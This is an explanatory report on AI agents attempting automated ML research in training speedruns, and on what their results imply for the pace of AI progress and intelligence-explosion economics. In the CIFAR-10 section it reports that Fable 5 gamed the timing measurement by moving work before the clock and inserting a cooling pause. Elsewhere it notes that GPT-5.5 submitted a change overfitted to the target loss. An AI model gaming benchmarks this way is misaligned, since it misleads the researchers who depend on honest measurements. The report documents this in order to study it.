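METR's comparison includes chip costs for the agents but not for the human contestants. The contestants' chip costs were modest, so adding them would change little. Experiments accounted for 70 to 90 percent of most agents' spending, and METR thinks its setup encouraged waste. The contestants made progress with far fewer experiments, presumably because they chose them better.

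The maintainer judged about 70 percent of the two models' ideas worth merging into the contest code, but described most of them as "fiddling with knobs" that would be less useful for other models. Opus 4.8 got most of its gain by giving the last stage of training a larger share of the steps, which let it cut 60 of the 1,450 steps. The maintainer's favourite was GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data, worth about 0.4 percent, which it found by examining step timings in its logs. People often contribute changes of this kind.

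The maintainer rejected changes that worked only because they were fitted to the exact target. One such change, from GPT-5.5, stopped updating part of the network once the loss was within about 0.001 of the goal. If only changes the maintainer would accept are counted, the improvements shrink to roughly 0.5 percent for GPT-5.5 and 0.9 percent for Opus 4.8.

METR chose a recent record as the starting point because models have memorized older ones. In earlier runs from record 12, Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements" and named changes that people had made in later records. There was no sign that any of the models had memorized records after number 78. But the code for record 78 already contained some changes made by AI agents, so other agents had probably already found some of the improvements that these six could have found. The companies that built the models also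 haven't disclosed whether they trained them on the contest. Such training would make the models' results better than they would be on an unfamiliar problem.

METR describes the agents' progress as L-shaped, with quick early gains and little afterwards, which fits the apple-picking model. But it also found that the newer models kept improving by a roughly constant amount each time their spending doubled, up to several thousand dollars. Such returns diminish quickly but have no fixed ceiling. One run per model is too little evidence to tell whether gains stop at a limit like λ or just become more expensive.

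### Prime Intellect's search for better optimizers

Another track of the speedrun counts training steps instead of seconds. Contestants can change only the optimizer and related settings, such as the learning-rate schedule and the starting weights. There is no time limit, so a method that needs fewer steps may still use more computation.

Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two weeks of work on this track by two agents, one running GPT-5.5 and one running Claude Opus 4.7. They did about 10,000 training runs using 14,000 hours of H200 time, which would cost $21,000 to $42,000 at the chip prices used so far. By May 2026, Opus 4.7 had reached the target in 2,930 steps and GPT-5.5 in 2,950, while the human record was 2,990, so the better result was a 2 percent improvement.

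The agents built heavily on public human work. They could read other contestants' submissions, and a variant of Muon that a contestant had posted became central to Opus 4.7's best recipe. Opus 4.7 found the variant only because Prime Intellect had restarted the agent after it stopped working. Staff intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on progress. Early on, staff had to tell the agents to keep improving on each new record instead of stopping once they had beaten the reference result.

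One part of the experiment tested whether the agents, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, could make discoveries of their own. Every idea had to pass a novelty check, and neither agent improved on the baseline. This is the most direct evidence on new ideas from these models, but the trial was small. Prime Intellect's *experiments autonomous speedrunning* lists 335 runs for this part out of 10,428 recorded, and Opus 4.7 did only 81 of the 335.

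Poor testing may also have hidden some good ideas. When the agents tried a new optimizer, they didn't always readjust basic settings such as the learning rate first, and Prime Intellect suspects they dropped promising methods too early. Wen and colleagues found the opposite mistake, in which the old optimizer was badly tuned. The agents also tended to add components without checking whether the old ones still helped. In the best recipe, removing harmful parts and readjusting some settings saved about 20 steps.

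### Newer models without internet access

In August 2026, Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reported a larger test, with 153 runs of 18 models. The agents had no internet access, partly because the earlier agents might have paid too much attention to other people's submissions. Each run had eight H200 chips and started from a lightly tuned baseline that needed 3,290 steps. The best human result claimed at the time was 2,600 steps. The table below shows some of the results from Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*.

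| Model | Steps after one day | Best result | Days of work | Share of the gap to 2,600 closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 | 54% |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 | 8% |

Fable 5 saved 280 steps on its first day and 284 over the next 7.7 days, or about 37 a day. Its daily savings fell sharply but had not reached zero. Small differences between models mean little, because two runs of the same model typically differed by about 54 steps after a day and because Prime Intellect continued only the most promising runs.

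The baseline needed 1.21 times as many steps as Fable 5's final recipe. If steps were the same as compute, that would just pass the threshold of 1.2 for a large gain, and the chips would have cost only $2,500 to $5,000. But the recipe combined many small changes, all similar to methods in published research. Prime Intellect found no fundamentally new method in any of the 153 runs and could not tell whether this was because of the contest or the models.

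Most models proposed similar ideas, but the best ones tested them more carefully. They reran experiments with borderline results and retried rejected ideas after the recipe had changed. Fable 5 also tried pairs of changes that worsened results separately but improved them together, and one late retest saved 31 steps. Weaker models abandoned families of methods after a single run, and Grok 4.5 twice lost a useful technique because of bugs in its code. How much an agent finds therefore depends on persistence and skill with noisy experiments as well as on its ideas.

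GPT-5.5 took part in both of Prime Intellect's experiments. It got down to 2,950 steps in May, when it could read public submissions, but only to 3,234 in August, when it couldn't. The August run was much shorter and had to pass a stricter test, which added 40 steps to the baseline, so the two results aren't fully comparable. Even so, the 284-step gap suggests that much of its success in May came from ideas people had posted.

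Prime Intellect also cites NanoGPT-Bench, a test by Intology in which agents had about 2.7 days on eight H100 chips and no internet. The agents recovered less than 10 percent of the progress people had made in five months.

### Why the starting code matters

The CIFAR-10 speedrun, the contest on images, shows more clearly how the starting code affects results. Fulcrum's *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* reports five runs for each of three models. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not improve the best existing code, which trains in 1.98 seconds. Starting from an older version that takes 2.59 seconds, each cut the measured time by about 23 percent.

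Fable 5 cut the best code's time by 7.6 percent, to 1.83 seconds. Its version trained first on shrunken images, which take less computation to process, and moved to full-size ones later. People had long used this trick in contests with larger images, but nobody had used it in this one. Fable 5 found some form of it in four of its five runs.

This looks like the new burst that the apple-picking model predicts when a better AI model arrives, but the limit on the older models was not sharp. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both considered the same trick and never tried it. In one run, Opus 4.8 put the trick on a list of ideas but missed the gain because it wrongly concluded that existing code already used it.

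The table brings together the cuts that three models made in training time or training steps, starting from different code.

| Starting code | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older CIFAR-10 code | 23% | 23% | Not tested |
| Lightly tuned NanoGPT optimizer | 1.7% | 8% | 17% |
| Best CIFAR-10 code | 0% | 0% | 7.6% |
| NanoGPT record 78 | 1% | 1.5% | Not tested |

Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 made clearly larger gains on less optimized code. GPT-5.5 was a partial exception, since it did little better with the lightly tuned optimizer than with record 78.

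The 23 percent figures are inflated. Fulcrum had lengthened the older code's training schedule so it would reliably reach the target accuracy, and the models got most of their improvement by shortening it again. The measurements also included some cheating. Fable 5's apparent gain on the best code was 22 percent until Fulcrum removed the cheats. In its best run, Fable 5 moved work to before the clock started and added a 60-second pause to let the chip cool.

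Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had memorized all of the older CIFAR-10 code, and Fulcrum could not rule out that they also remembered ideas from the newer version. In general, an agent that starts further behind the best code can recall or work out again more of the published improvements. Human contestants took the same route in 2024. Agents can now do much of that work in days, but this isn't the same as discovering something new.

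An AI system from the company Hiverge produced the best CIFAR-10 code. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 may therefore have failed to improve it more because another agent had already found the easy gains than because people had optimized it so much. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to run the same agent on code that only people had optimized and on equally fast code that agents had worked on.

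Cunningham and Shetty collected several other reports of success, which also come from different starting points. In the most extreme, an agent achieved a 142-fold speedup on a task in AlgoTune, a collection of numerical problems, by replacing plain Python code with calls to a fast standard library. Any experienced programmer could have made that change, so the speedup mainly reflects how slow the original code was.

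Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch project, from March 2026, started from code he had already tuned by hand. Over about two days, an agent tried some 700 changes to a small language model on one H100, with about five minutes of training for each. It kept about 20, which together cut the time to reach GPT-2's level by about 11 percent. Training for all 700 would take 58 hours and cost $90 to $175, excluding charges for the model that ran the agent.

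That is far cheaper per 1 percent than anything in METR's runs, which suggests that Karpathy's code still had many easy gains left. Each change gained only about half a percent on average. Most adjusted existing settings, and at least one just changed the random seed, so any gain from it was luck. Karpathy called the adjustments real but said the work was "not novel, ground-breaking 'research' (yet)".

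Two systems have found larger improvements in code that experts had worked on. AlphaEvolve, which Google described in June 2025, uses Gemini models to write many versions of a program, test them and build on the best. It sped up an important routine for training Gemini by 23 percent. It also found a better way to schedule jobs, which recovered 0.7 percent of Google's worldwide computing power. TTT-Discover, from January 2026, keeps training its model while it works on a problem. It made a routine used in AlphaFold more than 15 percent faster than the best human version.

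These gains are large only for the parts they improve. If a routine takes 10 percent of training time and becomes 1.23 times as fast, the whole training run becomes about 1.02 times as fast. The experts who set the AlphaFold task considered the TTT-Discover result legitimate but thought it used a strategy similar to that of the best human solutions and executed it better. Both developers chose which successes to publish, so readers can't tell from these results how often such searches fail.

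### A larger gain that the agents missed

Using models available by August 2026, none of these agents found a single idea that made a whole training run at least 1.2 times as fast. The reason could be that well-optimized code had no such ideas left to find, but a result from October makes that much less likely, at least for the NanoGPT speedrun.

By then, the record had fallen from 77.34 seconds in June to 39.9. On 28 October 2026, *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) reported cutting it to 6.7 seconds, a nearly sixfold gain. The method looks up n-grams, which are short runs of consecutive tokens, and gives the model hints based on them, so the model presumably doesn't have to learn common phrases itself. If the result holds, it is by far the largest step in the contest's history. At METR's rate of $2,500 for each 1 percent, an equal gain in small steps would have cost about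 $440,000.

The figure is Brunborg's own, and the organisers could still reject the entry. The method may also help much less in a large model, which learns common phrases anyway. If the result holds, it would be a very large gain on this task but not yet a high-impact discovery for AI in general.

But the contest's data and chips are fixed, so the large gain was probably already available when METR's agents spent up to $10,000 each and found gains of 1 or 1.5 percent. Those small gains show what GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 could find, but they are almost no evidence of how much remained. Skilled contestants had also missed the large gain for more than two years. That fits the hypothesis that crowded fields overlook occasional large gains, although one example can't show how common they are.

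Newer models may be more capable. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents' estimated success rate on research tasks that take people two to four hours rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. Brunborg's result would be a good test of whether this improvement extends to large discoveries. Researchers could give agents the 39.9-second code and see whether any of them proposes the hints. The models' training data would need to end before he published the idea.

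## What each answer implies for the pace of AI progress

If the n-gram result holds, people and agents had both overlooked a large, cheap gain for years. The future pace of AI depends more on how many such gains remain than on how often people now find them. If cheap discoveries have become rarer because earlier researchers used them up, agents will also find few. If they have become rarer only because people stopped running small experiments, agents that run thousands of them may find many gains at once.

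The same problem arises if cheap discoveries are as frequent as ever. People may be finding ideas soon after they become possible, or working through old ones that earlier researchers missed.

| Reason | Cheap finds today | Large gains waiting | New ones appearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searchers used up the supply | Few | Few | Few |
| Researchers look elsewhere | Few | Many | Few or many |
| New ideas keep appearing | Steady | Few | Many |
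| Earlier researchers overlooked a stock | Steady | Many | Few |

### Measuring a jump in years of progress

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) measures an abrupt advance by how many years early it arrived. In its example, a record that had been rising by two units a year stood at 600 units five years ago, and a new development has now taken it to 800. The 200-unit gain equals 100 years of progress at the previous rate but took only five years, so it is a 95-year discontinuity. The project calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and a jump of 100 years or more large.

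Algorithmic progress multiplies, so at a threefold improvement a year, a gain of g is worth log g / log 3 years.

| Gain | Example | Worth at 3 times a year | Worth at 10 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.26 | Muon's first speedrun record | 2.5 months | 1.2 months |
| 10 | Long reasoning in mathematics and science | 2.1 years | 1 year |
| 59,000 | Ten years of threefold progress | 10 years | 4.8 years |

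No known idea since 2023 comes close to delivering ten years of progress at once. Even the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, about 77-fold at 2017 levels of compute, equals about four years of progress at threefold a year. The n-gram method's nearly sixfold speedup equals about 13 months of progress at the speedrun's average pace since June 2024, or about two years at its slower pace since January 2025.

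Large jumps are rare in other technologies too. AI Impacts examined 38 trends, chosen because they seemed likely to contain jumps, and found that 20 had at least one jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the earlier rate. Only ten events caused a jump of more than a century that clearly broke with the earlier trend. The ratings of chess programs from 1984 to 2018 contained no ten-year jump. AlexNet, a neural network that helped start the deep-learning boom, did not cause one in image recognition when it won a major contest in 2012. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* concludes that no argument so far justifies expecting a large jump in AI more than in other technologies, but treats the question as open.

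The size of a jump also depends on the measure. Nuclear weapons increased the energy released per unit of weight by as much as about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate would have, but AI Impacts found no clear advance in cost-effectiveness. Similarly, the jump from long reasoning looks much more abrupt when measured by training compute than by the total cost of running a model.

A discovery can also change the rate of progress without causing a large jump. Book production in Western Europe doubled every 104 years until shortly after the invention of the printing press, when it began to double every 43 years. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI ability and attributes the acceleration to reasoning models.

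### Why many finds can make a smooth trend

Suppose methods improve threefold a year on average, and discoveries are all the same size and arrive at random. Progress in any one year then depends on how many discoveries arrive that year.

| Size of each gain | Average number a year | Progress in a typical year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 110 | 2.7 to 3.3 times in about seven years out of ten |
| 1.2 | 6 | 2.1 to 4.3 times in about seven years out of ten |
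| 10 | 0.5 | None in about six years out of ten, at least tenfold in the rest |

Six gains a year, each by a factor of 1.2, would all count as large here, but they would produce a fairly smooth trend. A company that releases a model every six months would include about three of these gains in each model. Outsiders would then see a jump by a factor of 1.73, even though no single discovery was that large.

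This calculation doesn't include the cost of a discovery, so progress can be smooth even when cheap discoveries are frequent. Progress can also stay uneven after cheap discoveries disappear, if an expensive project brings a tenfold gain every few years.

### What automated researchers would find

If the cheap discoveries have already been made, a larger workforce speeds up progress only briefly. Suppose a company's staff would triple efficiency over the next year, and agents then multiply research effort by ten and hold it there. The Jones research equation gives the following progress, counting each tripling of efficiency as one year.

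| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff alone, strong depletion (β = 1) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Ten times the effort, strong depletion (β = 1) | 2.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Ten times the effort, no depletion (β = 0) | 10 | 10 | 10 |

If depletion is strong, the larger workforce keeps its early lead, but by the third year it is barely faster than the staff alone. Sudden progress from a cheap idea would be unlikely. Agents could still find small gains, as speedrun contestants did after they stopped finding large ones.

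If cheap discoveries are becoming rarer because researchers are looking elsewhere, the shortage will last only until somebody looks for them. A company could end it by giving a few small teams modest budgets and the freedom to try unusual methods. Agents would make this cheaper, and outsiders could do it too, so a sudden advance might not come from the companies with the most compute. But agents may overlook the same ideas as people, because they learn from what people have written. In Prime Intellect's 153 runs, the agents proposed only methods that resembled published ones. Gains that nobody has written about could then go undiscovered until a person or a better model thought of them, and progress would remain uneven.

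If cheap discoveries persist because new ideas keep appearing, agents can make those discoveries only as fast as the ideas appear. Suppose six ideas, each giving a 1.2-fold gain, become possible each year and people soon find them all. Agents would find each one a little sooner, but progress would stay at threefold a year.

The effect of automation then depends on where new ideas come from. If they come from larger models, agents that have exhausted the current supply must wait for the next model. If they come from combining earlier ideas, agents can also speed up the arrival of new ones. Suppose every two discoveries lead to one more on average. Ten discoveries would lead to five more, then two or three, and eventually to about 20 in all. If each discovery led to at least one more on average, the supply would not run out.

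### A stock of overlooked gains

Now suppose that earlier researchers overlooked ten ideas, each offering a 1.2-fold gain. If the gains multiply fully, the total is 6.2-fold, or 1.7 years of progress at threefold a year. If people found two of the ideas a year, cheap discoveries would keep coming steadily for five years. If agents found all ten in three months, progress from those ideas alone would run at nearly seven times the usual rate.

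Afterwards, progress would return to its earlier trend unless new gains appeared, and it might fall below that trend. If people had been finding two of these ideas a year, the ideas would have supplied a third of threefold yearly progress. Once those ideas ran out, the other sources of progress would bring only about a twofold improvement a year.

By AI Impacts' measure, the burst would put the field about 1.4 years ahead of schedule. A ten-year jump would require about 60 such ideas. The ideas may also yield less together than their separate gains suggest, as four changes to the Transformer did in the ablations by Gundlach and colleagues. With the same shortfall, the ten ideas would bring only a 1.5-fold gain, or about four and a half months of progress.

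Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, in effect argues that AI research still has many easy discoveries left. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* quotes his view that AI research resembles the mathematics at which current models excel, where great persistence unlocks "a ton of low-hanging fruit". The comparison is weak in one respect, because a program can check a formal proof cheaply, while a researcher may have to train a large model to learn whether a new method works.

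### When progress could keep accelerating

A burst of progress fades when the stock it draws on runs out, but acceleration could last longer if better AI increased research effort faster than discoveries became harder to make. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call this self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that AI progress speeds up without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. They avoid "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because people use it inconsistently. Toby Ord, for example, applies it in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* even to cases where people still do almost all the work.

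Eth and Davidson, writing for Forethought in 2025, considered a company whose AI systems do all its research on a fixed set of chips. In the simplest version, software that needs half the computation lets the company run twice as many AI researchers, so research effort doubles whenever efficiency doubles. Progress accelerates if research effort grows faster than research gets harder, which happens when β is below 1, meaning that r, the returns to research, is above 1.

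Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes six months.

| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 2 | 6 months | 4.2 months | 3 months | 2.1 months |

Eth and Davidson argue that r is probably above 1. They estimate that AI software doubles in efficiency about every six months, and that the research effort behind it has grown more slowly. Six months is a compromise between estimated doubling times of roughly eight months for training a model and four for running one. The eight-month estimate leaves out improvements made after pretraining, and the four-month estimate includes the effects of cheaper hardware and lower profit margins.

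They stress that their argument doesn't need a discontinuous jump. Each doubling in the table could consist of about four 1.2-fold gains, no larger than earlier ones but arriving faster. Christiano argued in 2021 that progress would be gradual. According to thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*, he said in November 2026 that AI was on pace for very rapid progress very soon, and called for a pause until alignment and security improve.

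### Compute for experiments and for training

Eth and Davidson see two main obstacles to such an acceleration. A fixed number of chips limits how many experiments AI researchers can run at once, and each new generation of AI may take months to train. They expect better algorithms to reduce both, because past improvements have made experiments and training runs more efficient.

How severely compute limits experiments depends heavily on what discoveries cost. With $1 billion of compute, a company could run 200,000 experiments at $5,000 each but only 200 at $5 million each. A huge number of AI researchers would have useful work to do if small experiments can identify good ideas, but most would be waiting for chips if only large ones can.

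In METR's speedrun tests, agents spent most of their budget on experiments. If the agents' own thinking had been free, the same budget would typically have bought only 1.1 to 1.4 times as many experiments. Better agents could get more from a limited number of experiments by choosing them more carefully, as human contestants did, but nobody has established how much this can help. Cunningham and colleagues report that Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate how well research labour can replace experimental compute, but got inconclusive results.

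Training compute could be a separate limit, because some ideas pay off only in large runs. To show this, Cunningham and colleagues give a deliberately extreme formula:

C = min(A, T) × T

C is the model's ability, A is the quality of its algorithms, and T is its training compute. min(A, T) is the smaller of A and T.

| Algorithms (A) | Training compute (T) | Ability (C) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 40 |
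| 10 | 10 | 100 |
| 100 | 10 | 100 |
| 100 | 20 | 400 |

Raising A from 4 to 10 helps, but raising it from 10 to 100 has no effect until the developer has more compute. An automated researcher might therefore find much better methods that its company couldn't yet use or even test. Agents would also gain less from a stock of overlooked ideas if those ideas needed more compute than the developer had.

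Cunningham and colleagues counter that researchers may have found so many scale-dependent methods because they expected compute to keep growing. Agents with a fixed amount of compute would have reason to look for methods that improve small runs, as academic labs already do to some extent. Rapid progress could then continue, but only if research changed direction. More capable AI could also raise revenue and so pay for more chips, though this would take longer than improving software.

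Even with enough compute, progress can stall if agents improve only part of the system. Suppose two necessary processes each take half of the computation. If agents make one of them ten times as efficient, the whole becomes 1.8 times as efficient. Even if that process needed no computation, the whole would be only twice as efficient, a gain equal to about eight months of progress at the threefold rate. Cunningham and colleagues call such temporary bursts "growth spurts". They expect agents to help most where results take few resources to check, such as making a model run faster, and less with designing new architectures.

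### How strong the feedback is now

People still do much of the research, so the present condition differs from the fully automated case. Cunningham and colleagues multiply three quantities, and progress accelerates by itself if the product exceeds 1:

- r, the returns to research;
- the proportional rise in research effort when AI becomes more capable; and
- the rise in capability when algorithms become more efficient.

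They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, which Ho, Denain and colleagues built from many benchmarks. They assume that algorithmic progress and research effort have both grown threefold a year, which makes r equal to 1. Past models suggest that multiplying effective compute by about 2.7 adds 6.5 points to the index. One extra point must therefore raise research effort by about 1/6.5, or 15 percent.

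The paper estimates the actual rise by comparing two Claude models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In a later Anthropic survey, staff said that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is 9 percent per point, compounded, which is well below 15 percent.

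If algorithms become 10 percent more efficient and r is 1, the next 10 percent gain requires 10 percent more effort. At the current strength of the feedback, the better models add only about 5.5 percent to that effort, which is not enough to make up for the increased difficulty.

The result is sensitive to r. Using the range of values from earlier estimates of progress and effort changes the answer as follows.

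| Yearly algorithmic progress | Yearly growth in effort | r | Rise in effort needed per ECI point | Strength of the loop at 9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.3 times | 0.75 | 20% | 0.4 |
| 3 times | 3 times | 1 | 15% | 0.6 |
| 10 times | 4.3 times | 1.6 | 10% | 0.9 |
| 10 times | 2.7 times | 2.3 | 7% | 1.3 |

If progress is tenfold and effort grows at the rate of Anthropic's staff, the loop would already be strong enough. But Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold productivity figure is very likely too high, which would make every value in the last column too high. They also think the effect of each point has been rising, so an average since early 2025 may understate the current effect.

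In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam estimated that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' central estimates imply a shortfall of less than a factor of two. Naam accepts that AI already helps to improve AI and expects very rapid progress. But he doubts that even fully automated research would cause an explosion, because he expects each increase in ability to produce less additional research and further progress to need far more compute and money. According to Noahpinion, Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also conclude from an economic model that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

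Acceleration might also be narrow. Agents could get much better at improving algorithms and solving other problems with checkable answers, but progress more slowly on messier work. The feedback inside AI companies could then pass the threshold without a comparable acceleration in the wider economy.

### Reports from inside the laboratories

AI companies report that their systems are doing much more of their research. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) cites Anthropic's statement that its systems did 26 percent of its internal AI research and development in August 2026 with only general supervision, up from about 1 percent earlier in the year. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's report that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months.

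These figures measure how much companies use AI, not how much faster they make discoveries. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per person in the second quarter of 2026 as before coding agents, but The Decoder quotes the company's warning that the eightfold increase is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR calculated that, if the new code was as good and as concise as the old, coding agents must still have at least doubled researchers' output. He presents this as his own opinion, and some of his colleagues disagree.

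METR published the most direct evidence on 5 November 2026, after 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's staff and internal data. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) since October 2025 as before. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of it, mainly by assisting human researchers.

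Anthropic's published estimates of the speedup are below a doubling. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports an estimate of 1.7 from the documentation for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 model, and explains that METR's estimate is higher because it includes unreleased models. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports an earlier estimate of 1.5 or more from the documentation for Opus 5.5. METR's wider range for the true acceleration, 1.3 to 3, includes all these figures, so nobody has yet established that a doubling has occurred or will last.

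If the acceleration is real, Anthropic's methods may be improving far more than twice as fast as before. Suppose its training compute still grows 4.5 times a year, about the historical rate for leading models, and its methods previously improved threefold a year. For compute and methods together to advance 1.9 times as fast on a log scale, methods would have to improve about 30-fold a year. That equals about 19 improvements of 20% each year, instead of six. But this calculation credits better methods with any rise in benchmark scores that compute doesn't explain, including gains from training aimed at the kinds of tasks in the index.

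METR warns that the index covers tasks with easily checked answers and may exaggerate the real improvement. The earlier pace may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent one look faster. In informal polls, employees using the best internal model estimated that they were 12 times as productive, but METR considers these polls very weak evidence.

METR saw no important shortage of algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, though it has little confidence in that conclusion. The public can't check it because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said disclosing exactly what drives the speedup would risk giving others a roadmap. Outsiders therefore can't tell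 whether the speedup comes from many small gains, a few large ones or better data, or what any of these cost to find.

A doubling of the pace doesn't show that acceleration has become self-sustaining either. A useful research tool will speed up a company's progress for a while even if r is low. Anthropic's staff and compute were also growing at the same time. McCandlish has promised a report with the company's own analysis. Cunningham and colleagues list the data that would help most: how fast algorithms improve inside the laboratories, how research spending divides among staff, experiments and AI agents, and what share of technical advances AI produces.
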